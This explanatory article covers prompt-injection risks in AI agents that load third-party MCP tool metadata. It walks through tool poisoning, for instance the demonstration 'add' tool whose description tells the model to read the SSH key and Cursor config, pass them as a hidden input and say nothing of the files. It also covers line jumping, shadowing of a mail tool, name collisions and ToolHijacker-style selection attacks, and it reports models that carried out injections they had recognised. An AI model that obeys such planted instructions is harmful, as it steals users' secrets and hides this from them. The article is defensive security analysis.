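# Security risks when AI agents load third-party tool and plugin metadata

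## How an agent learns what tools it has

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model can only read and write text, so to search a mailbox or edit a file, it writes output that another program reads and acts on. Engineers call each such action a tool. The model cannot inspect the code behind a tool. It receives only a name, a written description and a list of accepted inputs. This is called tool metadata, and in many agents it comes from third parties who built neither the agent nor the model.

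Most security research on tool metadata concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In its July 2026 release announcement, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Host, client, server and model

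The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program, a code editor or a coding agent. A server is a program that offers tools. For each server it connects to, the host creates a client, a small component that talks only to that server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation uses Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, as an example. The editor creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and a second when it then connects to a file-system server.

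According to the same documentation, MCP covers only the exchange of context, and each application decides how to use its model. A server therefore sends text to the host rather than directly to the model, and the host's code determines how much of that text the model receives, and when.

A local server runs on the user's own machine. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client launches it as a subprocess, and the two exchange messages over standard input and output (stdio), the text channels that an operating system gives every process. A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, and the host reaches it over the web. In Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, the user lists local servers in a configuration file with the command that starts each one, and the application runs those commands whenever it launches. The Model Context Protocol setup guide warns that these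 servers have the permissions of the user's account, so they can do anything to files that the user could do by hand. A remote server doesn't get this access, but it does receive whatever the host sends it.

### From the tool list to the tool call

Take a user who has connected a chat program to a server for tide tables and asks when high water is in Bristol tomorrow. Before the question arrives, usually as the program starts up, the host has launched or contacted the server, and the client has sent it a `tools/list` request. This step is enumeration: finding out which tools exist before using any of them. The messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for writing requests and replies in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields. The server replies with one entry per tool, and an entry might look like this:

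```json
{
  "name": "tide_times",
  "title": "Tide tables",
  "description": "Returns high and low water for a port on one day. Use it for questions about tides.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "port": { "type": "string", "description": "Name of the port" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "Day, as YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["port", "date"]
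  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The fields have different readers.

| Field | Who reads it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Model and host program | The model writes it when proposing a call; the program uses it to find the right tool |
| `title` | User interface | A label for the user |
| `description` | Model | What the tool does and when to use it |
| `inputSchema` | Host program and model | The program can check the inputs against it; the model reads it to fill them in |
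| `annotations` | Host program | Hints about behaviour, for instance to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation |

The Model Context Protocol specification calls the `description` field human-readable but doesn't prescribe a user interface, so a host may show the user only the two-word title in the table and give the model the whole description. The schema also contains prose, since each parameter can have its own description, and the model reads that text too when it reads the schema. The annotation is only the server's own claim, which the specification requires clients to distrust unless they trust the server.

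The host collects the entries from all its servers into one registry and places them in the model's context, the text the model works from. When the user asks about Bristol, the model produces a structured proposal containing the name `tide_times`, a port and a date. The host intercepts this, sends the server a `tools/call` request with the same name and arguments, and adds the server's answer to the conversation. The model then writes its reply. The model itself never executes anything. A host can ask the user before making the call, and the specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse.

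The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page lists as a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. The host keeps the conversation history and enforces this isolation. The isolation limits what servers receive, but one model still receives all of their descriptions together, so it reads a tide server's text in the same pass as a mail server's.

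Hosts with many servers increasingly avoid loading every tool definition at once. The Model Context Protocol guidance for client developers compares about 150,000 tokens (words or word fragments that models process as units) of definitions loaded up front with about 2,000 loaded on demand. It recommends loading on demand once definitions fill more than a small share of the context, for example 1 to 5 percent. The host still fetches the full list, but at first gives the model only a search tool. The model searches, gets back a few names with brief descriptions, and loads the full definition of the tool it wants. This reduces the amount of third-party text that the model reads in any one conversation. It also means that a description's wording can affect whether the model finds the tool, since a search that matches on descriptions will favour tools whose authors wrote the descriptions to match.

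### Tools, resources and prompts

Tools are one of three things a server can offer, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) page separates them by who is in control. The model decides when to use a tool. The host application decides when to use a resource, which is a piece of data such as a file or a database schema. The user decides when to use a prompt, which in MCP means a ready-made template that the user picks from a menu or calls up with a slash command. (Elsewhere "prompt" usually means the entire text that a model receives.)

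Each entry in a resource listing gives an address and a name, and may add a title, a description, icons, a file type and a size. It can also carry annotations stating whether the data is meant for the user or the model, how important it is on a scale from 0 to 1, and when it last changed. The listing doesn't include the data, which the client gets by sending a separate `resources/read` request. The application controls which resources are used, but this need not involve a person. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) page, a host may let the user pick resources from a list, or it may include them automatically based on its own rules or the model's selection. In the automatic case, nobody has looked at the resource before it reaches the model.

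A server can also supply prose in its reply to `server/discover`, a request for general information about the server. The reply may include a field named `instructions`, which the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) page defines as natural-language guidance for language models on using the server well. The protocol thus lets a third party write instructions to the model in a field labeled for that purpose.

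### Manifests and skills

Agents also receive similar material outside MCP. A plugin is a package that adds functions to a host, and its manifest is a file that lists the plugin's name and version, the tools or commands it adds, and sometimes the programs to start. OpenAI's first ChatGPT plugins, launched in 2023, had a manifest with one description for the human and another for the model, so the division of readers in the table above is older than MCP.

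A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a type of task, such as filling in tax forms or preparing slides. The main file usually opens with a name and a short description. The model sees only these until a task seems to match, and then it reads the rest. Skills are harder to police than tool descriptions because they consist of commands by design, whereas a command in a tool description may look out of place. The MCP guidance for client developers also envisages a skill file that declares which servers it needs, with the host connecting them when the agent invokes the skill. If one of those servers is local, loading the skill's instructions also starts a program on that machine.

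### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an outside party that a model treats as an instruction. A classic example is a web page or email containing a sentence addressed to any AI system that reads it. Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in tool metadata.

A model can treat text in a tool definition as an instruction because it receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens. Before each run, software assembles this sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the tool definitions, the user's messages and the results of earlier calls. Special markers show where each part begins and ends, and training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and giving some parts more authority is a learned tendency that can fail. A careful programmer sends a query and the user's data to a database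 separately, so the database never executes the data. Language models have no equivalent second channel. Tool definitions usually appear near the start of the sequence. According to the developer guidance, most model providers store the opening part of the prompt for reuse, and that part includes the tool list.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, sorts nearly forty threats into twelve categories. It puts prompt injection and tool poisoning in the same category, as failures to keep data and control apart. It uses "prompt injection" only for instructions that arrive in the user's prompt, and counts poisoned metadata and poisoned data as separate threats. The mechanism is the same in all three cases, which is a reason to use the term for all of them.

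A host cannot tell the model to ignore instructions in tool metadata without breaking the tools, because descriptions are meant to influence the model. The second sentence of the tide tool's description, "Use it for questions about tides", is an instruction from a third party, and the model ought to follow it. The MCP specification advises tool authors whose tools store data to state in the description how long the data will last, so that the model can take this into account. A helpful description differs from a poisoned one in whether its influence serves the user, and the host cannot determine this from the text's format or position.

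### The revision of 28 July 2026

Accounts of MCP from before the summer of 2026, including the coalition's, describe a session that opens with a handshake. The client and server exchanged `initialize` messages to agree on a version and on each other's capabilities, and only then could the client ask for tools. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and the session. Every request now carries its own version and capability information, so a client may send `tools/list` as its first message. A client that wants an overview first can send `server/discover`, which servers must support but clients may skip. Hosts that also work with older local servers should try `server/discover` first and fall back to the handshake if the reply shows that the server does not support the new protocol.

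According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* page, a server must no longer vary its tool list from one connection to the next or alter it as a side effect of other requests. It may still vary the list by authorization, such as by showing an administrator more tools than a guest, and may change it over time. The rule helps security reviewers modestly, because on a server that follows it, a reviewer sees the same list as any other user with the same credentials at the same moment. However, a malicious server can ignore the rule, and a single client has no way to tell.

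Tool lists also come with a lifetime in milliseconds, during which the client may reuse its copy, and a scope, which determines whether a shared cache may give that copy to other users. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) page describes the lifetime as a hint and allows the server to change the underlying data before the lifetime ends, so tools with a five-minute lifetime may change within those five minutes. Servers built with the official Python kit mark their lists as stale immediately by default, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* page, and clients may ignore the hints. A client can subscribe to change notices, but delivery is not guaranteed.

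Finally, the MCP specification recommends but does not require that servers return their tools in the same order each time, although the release announcement presents this as a feature of the new lists. The stable order is meant to reduce costs by letting model providers reuse the stored opening of the prompt. The other changes to listing also make MCP cheaper to run at scale. None of these changes gives the host evidence that a tool's description is truthful, and even the server's name and version are still self-reported and unverified.

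### Text the model obeys, code the host runs

Loading tool metadata exposes the user in two ways, which call for different defences. In the first, the host puts a tool description containing an instruction into the model's context, and the model follows the instruction, perhaps by calling a different tool that the user installed for good reasons. This can happen with both local and remote servers. It depends on the model complying, so the same text may work on one model but not another.

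The second route of attack goes through the host program and does not require a model. The host must start a local server before asking it for its list of tools, so the server's startup code runs before the model reads anything. Even a model that resisted every injected instruction would not prevent this. A sandbox, which limits what the server process can reach, would not stop instructions injected through tool descriptions, because the host copies the descriptions out of the sandbox and gives them to the model.

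## Instructions placed in tool descriptions

Tool poisoning is text that reaches the model through a tool's name, description, schema or another part of its listing, and that was written to make the model act against the user's interests. It is still poisoning if every model refuses to follow it, just as a phishing email is still phishing if nobody clicks the link.

Invariant Labs, a company that builds security tools for agents, introduced the term "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) for malicious instructions in MCP tool descriptions that models can see and users cannot. But whether users can see the instructions depends on the host's interface, and displaying the whole text would not make it harmless. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines tool poisoning by location,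 as malicious instructions in tool metadata rather than in the user's input. This definition is more useful because a reviewer can apply it without knowing which host will load the tool.

### What the term leaves out

Some authors also use "tool poisoning" for malicious text in a tool's results. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) ties the term to how models process the outputs of external tools, and Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, calls malicious outputs "advanced" tool poisoning. The difference matters because a description reaches the model once the host has listed the tools, whereas a result reaches it only after the tool is called.

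Kosman, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, gives the example of a calculator with a clean description. When the model calls it, the code returns an error message requiring the user's private key to do the sum. The model fetches the key with a file-reading tool and calls the calculator again, which returns the right answer. Somebody who checked only the metadata would find nothing wrong. In a second version, which uses a weather tool, the code is clean too, and the message comes from the web service that the tool queries.

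The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct its call and retry. Kosman's calculator abuses this channel. The specification also advises clients to validate tool results before passing them to the model, but its list of security considerations for clients has no matching item for descriptions. A model's resistance to injection in one of these places is weak evidence of its resistance in the other. Citing earlier tests, *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that injection methods designed for tool results mostly fail when an attacker moves the same instructions into descriptions.

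A tool with an accurate description and malicious code is ordinary malware. For example, a tide server might return correct tide tables while also copying the user's documents. The model was right to choose the tool based on its description, and no amount of training would have prevented the theft. A tool with malicious instructions in its description, however, can have harmless code, because the model carries out those instructions using the user's other tools.

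A description can also be wrong by mistake. If the tide tool's author writes that times are local when they are in GMT, the user may miss the tide. The model cannot distinguish a mistake from a lie, so the difference mainly matters to whoever investigates afterwards. However, a deliberate falsehood can be tool poisoning even if it contains no command, because a model that accepts false information about the user's computer will act on it.

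### The arithmetic tool

Invariant Labs published its demonstration on 1 April 2025. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer wrote a server with one tool, `add`, and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The tool took two numbers and a text input called `sidenote`. Its description began with an accurate line about adding numbers. A passage below that line, marked as important, instructed the model to read two private files and pass their contents as the `sidenote`, and falsely claimed that the tool would not work otherwise. One file was Cursor's MCP configuration, which often contains passwords and access keys for other servers. The other was the user's SSH private key, which proves the user's identity to remote machines. The passage also told the model to fill its reply with an explanation of arithmetic and not mention the files.

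| Step | User | Host (Cursor) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Sees that a tool called `add` exists | Receives the full entry and copies it into the context | Receives the whole description, including the passage about files |
| Request | Asks for a sum | Passes the request on | Reads the request together with the description |
| File reading | Has asked for nothing that involves files | Carries out the reads that the model proposes | Receives the contents of both files |
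| Confirmation | Sees a dialog with a short tool name; even the extended view hides the key | Holds the complete call, stolen text included | Has proposed a call with two numbers and a long `sidenote` |
| Call | Has approved what looks like an addition | Sends all three inputs to the server | Waits for the result |
| Answer | Sees the sum and some talk about arithmetic | Adds the server's result to the conversation | Writes the reply in the way the description requested |

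The function behind `add` only returned the sum. The files had already been stolen when it ran, because they reached the server as an input to the call. A reviewer of the function's code would have noticed only an unused input. The host had no software flaw in the usual sense either, since it listed the tools, asked for confirmation and delivered the call as the protocol prescribes. According to Huang and colleagues, the attack succeeds on the client's side, in the model's reasoning, even though the tool runs on the server.

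The demonstration involved one tool and one editor, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. The attack also depended partly on Cursor's dialog, which hid the stolen text. Huang and colleagues ran a similar attack on seven clients and found that some dialogs include the full input but require the user to scroll sideways to read it.

### Influence before any call

In the arithmetic example, the model called the malicious tool. *Jumping the line*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how a server can do harm even if the model never calls its tools. The firm wrote a description for a tool that supposedly reports on the user's computer. According to the description, the computer runs an obscure operating system, nearly identical to Linux, on which every command must begin with a certain prefix. The system doesn't exist, and the prefix is a command that lets every account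 on the machine read and change the files in the user's home folder. The description also listed everyday questions for which the model should follow these rules without calling the tool. The applications that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix when they used other tools.

The firm calls this "line jumping" because the server influences the model before the user is asked for consent. The Model Context Protocol's principles require hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but a tool's description starts to influence the model as soon as the host places it in the context. The harmful command still has to run through some tool, and an alert user could spot the odd prefix and refuse. But the consent dialog, if one appears, is for a tool that the user chose and trusts.

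In other scenarios, the harm needs no tool call. Trail of Bits suggests that a description could lead the model to write code with subtle security holes, or to leave out security warnings when it summarizes a log. The harm would be in the model's reply, which no consent dialog covers. The firm reports no tests of these scenarios.

MCP's isolation of servers from one another doesn't prevent such attacks, because the model can pass data between them. Suppose a user has connected a mail server and a malicious server to the same chat program. The malicious server's description, which includes a request for recent mail, reaches the model over that server's own connection. The model proposes a call to the mail tool, and the host sends it over the mail connection. The emails come back the same way, and the host adds them to the conversation. The model then proposes a call to the malicious tool with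 the emails as an input, and the host delivers that call too. Each call and response travels over the proper connection, and the two servers never communicate directly.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes how researchers demonstrated this with real software. They connected a client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server, whose tool descriptions induced the client to hand over WhatsApp messages without the user's notice or approval. To prevent this, a host would also have to keep each server's tools in a separate context, for instance by giving them to a separate run of the model. That would remove much of the benefit of connecting several servers, such as being able to look up a tide and email it to a friend. Loading tool definitions on demand is a milder measure, but attackers can counter it by writing descriptions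 that match many searches.

### Names, schemas and other fields

The description is the obvious place for an instruction, but the model also reads other parts of a tool's metadata. Kosman tested four places in the input schema by altering the official Python kit and observing what Cursor did.

- He put an instruction where the data type of an input belongs. Cursor rejected the tool because the schema was no longer valid.
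- He put one in the list of required inputs. The model tried to comply, and Cursor then blocked the call because it contained an unknown input.
- He added a field that the schema format doesn't define. Cursor accepted it and the model followed the instruction.
- He left every field clean and gave one input a name that described the contents of a private key file. The model read the file and filled it in.

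The last result is the most difficult for defenders. The schema contained no sentences, and the model inferred what to supply from a label, so reviewers looking for suspicious instructions would have found none. In the first two tests, Cursor's validation of the schema and the call's inputs prevented the attack, but Kosman notes that other clients may be less strict.

Tool names have less room for instructions than descriptions do. The specification recommends at most 128 characters, limited to unaccented letters, digits and three punctuation marks, so a name can contain words but not spaces. Servers don't have to follow this recommendation. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested a tool name that contained a line break and a hidden comment. In seven of the software frameworks tested, the cloud service that provided the models rejected the name, and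 an eighth framework rejected it with its own name check.

Annotations can mislead the host as well as the model. Four of the current ones are yes-or-no values, such as whether a tool only reads data. These values can't contain instructions, but they can be false. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project warned in a March post on annotations that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. If the host skips its confirmation dialog for read-only tools, the false value removes a safeguard without involving the model, so this is deception of the host program rather than prompt injection. Annotations can also contain text, since the project's definition includes a free-form title. Shaikh and Montaruli tested instructions placed in annotations, and these worked in a substantial minority of runs. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which studies a system that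 lets web pages offer tools to agents in a browser, found that names, descriptions, schemas and annotations influence an agent's choice of tool to varying degrees.

A tool can also declare an output schema describing the form of its results. The specification says this helps models understand those results, so a host may pass the schema to the model, including any prose in it. An instruction in a resource listing reaches the model whenever the host shows it the listing, even if nobody opens the resource. An instruction in the resource itself is closer to one in a tool's results. The text that a server supplies for a prompt template can also contain an instruction. Shaikh and Montaruli include attacks through templates among the 25 kinds they distinguish, but couldn't test them because none of the frameworks gave access to templates.

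### Implicit poisoning

In implicit poisoning, a poisoned tool's description induces the model to misuse a more powerful, legitimate tool, and the poisoned tool itself is never called. Li and colleagues give an example in which a user asks the agent to read a file. Influenced by the poisoned description in its context, the model ignores the request and calls the user's own file-writing tool, which overwrites something sensitive such as an SSH key.

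The attack involves three tools: the legitimate tool that the user's request would normally trigger (here, the file reader), a more powerful legitimate tool that the attacker wants the model to use (the file writer), and the poisoned tool. The first part of the poisoned tool's description copies or paraphrases the file reader's description, so that the model treats the poisoned tool as relevant when the user asks to read something. The second part steers the model to the file writer. The attacker needs to know which tools the victim's server offers, which is public information for a published server, but doesn't need to see the user's requests or the model's internals.

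Li and colleagues automate the writing. One model proposes versions of the second part, and another model, given the combined tool list, answers a set of trial requests. A version earns one point for each trial in which this model calls the powerful tool, half a point if it calls the poisoned tool, and nothing otherwise. The half point reflects the definition, since a call to the poisoned tool means the attack has influenced the model but exposed the attacker. Versions that a third model classifies as malicious lose points. The best version goes into the next round with feedback on its failures.

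Monitoring tool calls would not expose this method, because the log would list the file writer, which the user installed on purpose, but not the malicious server. Since no call goes to the malicious server, it receives no data directly, and the attacker must rely on the legitimate tool to do all the damage or send the data out. A user whose other tools can neither change anything important nor contact the outside world therefore faces little risk from implicit poisoning.

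The literature uses "implicit" in at least three ways. Li and colleagues call poisoning implicit when the model never calls the poisoned tool. This section uses the word in that sense, so the arithmetic tool is a case of explicit poisoning. *MCPTox* (2025), a set of test cases for tool poisoning, applies "explicit" and "implicit" to the trigger instead. An explicit trigger is a request that matches the poisoned tool's supposed function, such as a question about the time, and an implicit trigger is a request for something else. In all its cases a legitimate tool carries out the harmful action, so even its "explicit" attacks would count as implicit here. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) uses "implicit" for descriptions that contain no malicious instruction but advertise their tool so well that the model chooses it over its rivals.

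### The structural argument

Many researchers think no patch will remove tool poisoning because it follows from the way agents work. The model must read descriptions to choose tools, descriptions are free text, and a model can't reliably tell documentation from a command. If so, anyone whose tool is on the list can try to give the model orders. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, argues for a strong version of this view, in which models process instructions and data as tokens they cannot tell apart, making prompt injection "a structural feature, not a fixable bug".

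A model has to read something about a tool in order to choose it, but the server's author doesn't have to write that text. A host's developers could replace the original descriptions with their own. They would still have to find out what each tool does, and for thousands of third-party tools the easiest source is the author. Hosts that let users connect any server they like therefore need the author's descriptions much more than a company that offers its staff a dozen tools it has examined.

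The protocol's designers also chose to allow free text in tool descriptions. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, the description field has no limits on length or content. They propose labeling each text as prose or instruction so that hosts can treat the two differently, but the attacker would fill in the label. Fixed vocabularies, such as the read-only annotation, leave no room for hidden instructions but convey little. A stricter format would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because Kosman's experiment shows that even an input's name can be enough for an attack.

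The dispute is about whether models can tell documentation from commands. One reason to doubt that they can is that honest descriptions, like the tide tool's, also instruct the model. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) surveyed 1,856 MCP tools and found operational constraints in about 77 percent of the descriptions of individual inputs. Shaikh and Montaruli collected 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, and several direct the model to use a different tool instead.

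*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) goes further and rejects the distinction between instructions and data as a basis for defence. In its example, the sender of an email requests a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. Whether the refund should be paid depends on whether the claim is true, and an agent that ignores all such claims will ignore real approvals too. The paper proposes judging an agent's actions by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, under which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms concern who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what authority it is sent. In the arithmetic demonstration, the agent sent the private key to a stranger on the authority of a false statement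 that the tool needed it.

They derive an informal impossibility argument from this and prove its central step. Suppose a tool description asks for a configuration file to check it for errors. One server with this description checks the file, and another keeps a copy. If the agent can't verify which server it is dealing with, it has the same information in both cases, so it must send the file with the same probability, p. It wrongly sends the file to the dishonest server with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest one with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add to 1, so an agent can lower one only by raising the other.

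Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof applies where two situations look identical to the agent, and they say that it doesn't establish that such a pair always exists. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can check, for example by verifying a digital signature or asking the user. Shaikh and Montaruli cite the work as an impossibility result, which is a stronger claim than Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make. The proof covers only attacks that make a request an honest tool might also make. It would not cover the arithmetic tool, because no honest adding tool needs a private key.

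The experiments in the paper used emails rather than tool metadata. In one, an attacking model tried to make an email assistant send a message that the user hadn't authorized, and could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three attempts. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67 percent for the original emails. In one published example, the assistant recognized the original email as a prompt injection, but the revised email contained a forged earlier message from the user, which the assistant accepted as genuine. Unlike an email assistant, a host knows which server each tool description came from, and no description ever comes from the user. Developers could train models never to treat a description as the user's words. That rule would not cover a false statement about what a tool needs, because descriptions are supposed to provide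 that information.

The main reply to the structural argument is that training can teach models to refuse, and Shaikh and Montaruli provide the best evidence for this. In July 2026 they ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through eleven agent frameworks, the libraries on which developers build agents, and through OpenAI's plain programming interface. None of this software contained an intentional defence against poisoned descriptions, so the differences between models came mostly from the models themselves. The attacks succeeded in 0.4 percent of valid runs with Claude Fable 5 and in almost half with Amazon Nova Pro. With Claude Opus 4.8 they succeeded 8 times out of 530, and the model explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. It could evidently tell the poisoned text from documentation in those cases, so the claim that models cannot tell instructions from data is too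 strong.

Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that a low rate may partly reflect training on similar attacks, since all the scenarios derive from published techniques. Every model also faced the same scenarios, and nobody adapted the attacks to the models that resisted them. The email assistant had also looked safe, at under 1 percent, until the attacker could revise the attack. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway. Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did about twice as badly as Mistral Large 2.

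Training a model to resist injection can even make its judgement worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist injected instructions. When the user had asked only for a summary and an email claimed authority for a reply, SecAlign sent the reply in 88 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for the ordinary Llama model. Neither model sent anything when given 4,300 emails with injections written by people, but SecAlign flagged only 55 percent of them as suspicious, compared with 90 percent for Llama. The test covered one training method on one older model, and Anthropic's recent models show that better outcomes are possible. Still, the results suggest that training a model to ignore the familiar signs of an attack may not teach it to judge whether an action is appropriate.

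The evidence supports a weaker version of the structural argument. Developers can train models to refuse requests that no legitimate tool would make. But to judge a request that a legitimate tool might make, the model needs information from outside the description, and somebody has to supply it. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of their findings to four organizations responsible for software between the server and the model, which rejected all five. LangChain, the most widely used of the frameworks, replied that its library should pass on tool information unchanged. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of the MCP developer kit pointed to the host's review of tool calls, and deepset, which develops the Haystack framework, said that users should vet a third-party server as they would any other outside service.

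## Descriptions that change how other tools are chosen and used

Because all connected tools share one context, each description can affect how the model treats the other tools. This can happen without malice. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 survey, describes tools that are reasonable individually but make an agent less effective when combined. Even a defence can affect other tools. In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) gave a malicious tool a warning that required the agent to inspect the tool's code before calling it. When another tool was present, the agent came to distrust both.

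An attacker can exploit the shared context in three ways.

| Case | The attacker's entry | Tool that runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Changes how the model uses another server's tool | The trusted tool, with the wrong inputs or for the wrong purpose |
| Name collision | Has the same name as a trusted tool | Whichever tool the host has filed under that name |
| Selection manipulation | Makes its own tool look like the best choice | The attacker's tool |

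The literature doesn't distinguish between these threats. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats, notes that studies use "name collision" and "shadowing attack" for overlapping ideas. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Unique names prevent collisions but do nothing about the other two threats.

### Shadowing

Invariant Labs used the term "shadowing" for an attack in which a malicious server's tool description changes how the agent behaves towards a trusted service. Suppose a user has connected a tide server and the company's mail server. Nobody has tampered with the mail server's `send_email` tool, which takes a recipient, a subject and a body. But the tide tool's description includes a false notice that outgoing mail must now go to a relay address, which will forward it.

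The user asks the agent to send the quarterly figures to a colleague. The model correctly chooses `send_email`, but enters the relay address as the recipient because it has read the notice. The call passes the host's check against the mail tool's schema because the address is well formed. The mail server then sends the figures to the attacker, even though the tide tool never ran.

Inspecting the mail tool would reveal nothing, since its code and description are unchanged. Requiring permission to send mail doesn't help either, because the user meant to let the agent do that. The only visible sign is the recipient's address, which a careful user might notice in a confirmation dialog. If the mail tool accepts blind copies, the attacker can keep the original recipient and add a hidden one, so the colleague still gets the figures and has no reason to complain.

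*MindGuard* (2025) distinguishes two forms of this attack, one in which the model calls a legitimate tool unrelated to the request and one in which it calls the right tool with malicious inputs. The file-overwriting attack by Li and colleagues is an example of the first, and the email example is the second. Altered inputs are harder to catch because a monitor that checks only whether the tool suits the request will approve the call.

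A harmless description may refer to another tool on its own server. A reference to another server's tool is more unusual, and the host can recognize it because each server sends its tool list over a separate connection. But a filter that searches for the names of other servers' tools would miss the notice in the example, which mentions only outgoing mail.

### Two tools with the same name

Microsoft launched and inspected 1,470 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers from two registries and found name collisions between 775 tools. The most common shared name, `search`, appeared on 32 servers. MCP had no formal namespaces, meaning no standard way to mark which server a name belongs to, and its recommended name format doesn't make names unique.

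Most name collisions are probably accidents. In *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reported that calls meant for the note-taking program Obsidian went to a GitHub tool with the same name. The mistake was discovered because the GitHub tool required an input that Obsidian's tool doesn't have. An attacker would copy the trusted tool's inputs as well as its name, so the call would go through without an error.

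A host can respond to a duplicate name in several ways, none of them free of risk.

- **Reject it.** According to Microsoft, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer kit, raises an error. This prevents calls from going to the wrong tool, but a malicious server can disable a trusted one by copying a name. If the host rejects only the later arrival, an attacker who connects first keeps the name.
- **Overwrite the earlier entry.** A program that files tools by name alone may do this without its developers having planned it. The attacker's server then receives every call meant for the trusted tool, along with the user's data.
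- **Rename one or both.** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a unique prefix to each name. Spring's *Interface McpToolNamePrefixGenerator* lets developers who use the Java framework define their own prefixes. A prefix based on the name a server gives itself is weak, because a malicious server can claim a trusted server's name. A prefix taken from the user's own configuration avoids this.

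Renaming is the best default because both tools remain usable and every call goes to a specific tool. But the model must still choose between two similar tools, so the attacker can keep using the description to influence that choice.

The host is the natural place to deal with collisions. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assigns each attack to the earliest point in the system with enough authority and information to prevent it. Registries and individual servers lack the information to prevent collisions because neither has access to the full set of servers a user combines. The paper's review of existing defences found persistent gaps at the host and in the supply chain, which includes registries.

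### Getting onto the shortlist and being chosen

An agent with a large library of tools usually selects one in two stages. A retriever converts the request and every tool description into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and picks the *k* descriptions closest to the request. The model then reads this shortlist and chooses a tool. A manipulated description therefore has to get its tool onto the shortlist and then get the model to choose it.

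Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, treat this as an optimization problem. In their attack, ToolHijacker, the attacker can publish a tool but cannot see the victim's library, retriever, model or requests. The attacker therefore builds a replica with *m* sample requests *q*₁ … *q*ₘ, a library *D*, a retriever and a model *M*, and looks for the tool entry *d* that maximizes

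(1/*m*) · Σᵢ **1**[ *M*(*q*ᵢ, Top-*k*(*q*ᵢ; *D* ∪ {*d*})) = *d* ]

Top-*k* is the shortlist for a request after the attacker has added an entry to the library. The term in square brackets is 1 if the model chooses the attacker's tool and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the share of sample requests for which the model chooses that tool. The attack works if an entry that is chosen in the replica is also chosen in the real system.

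It is hard to optimize a tool description directly, because changing a word either flips the model's choice or has no visible effect, so a search has little guidance on what to change next. Shi and colleagues split the description into two parts. The first resembles the sample requests and gets the tool onto the shortlist. The second gets the model to choose it, and the attacker refines this part through repeated trials. In one version, a language model proposes the revisions, while another uses the gradients of open models to decide which tokens to replace.

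The tests covered eight models that are now old, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two libraries of 199 and 9,650 tools. Each library had seven target tasks, and each task was phrased 100 ways. When a language model wrote the malicious description, GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool for 96 percent of requests in the small library and 85 percent in the large one. The lowest rate for any model was 70 percent. Hand-written injections succeeded against GPT-4o at most 32 percent of the time, largely because the retriever seldom shortlisted them.

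A further test on a single task shows why the attack needs both parts. With the retrieval part alone, the tool always reached the shortlist, but the model chose it only 5 percent of the time. The model chose it for 63 percent of requests with the persuasive part alone and for 99 percent with both.

Models trained with SecAlign or StruQ to resist injected instructions still chose the malicious tool at least 87 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of obvious instructions in the descriptions. Detectors that look for unnatural text caught at most three of the seven malicious entries in a library, though that sample is too small to give more than a rough detection rate.

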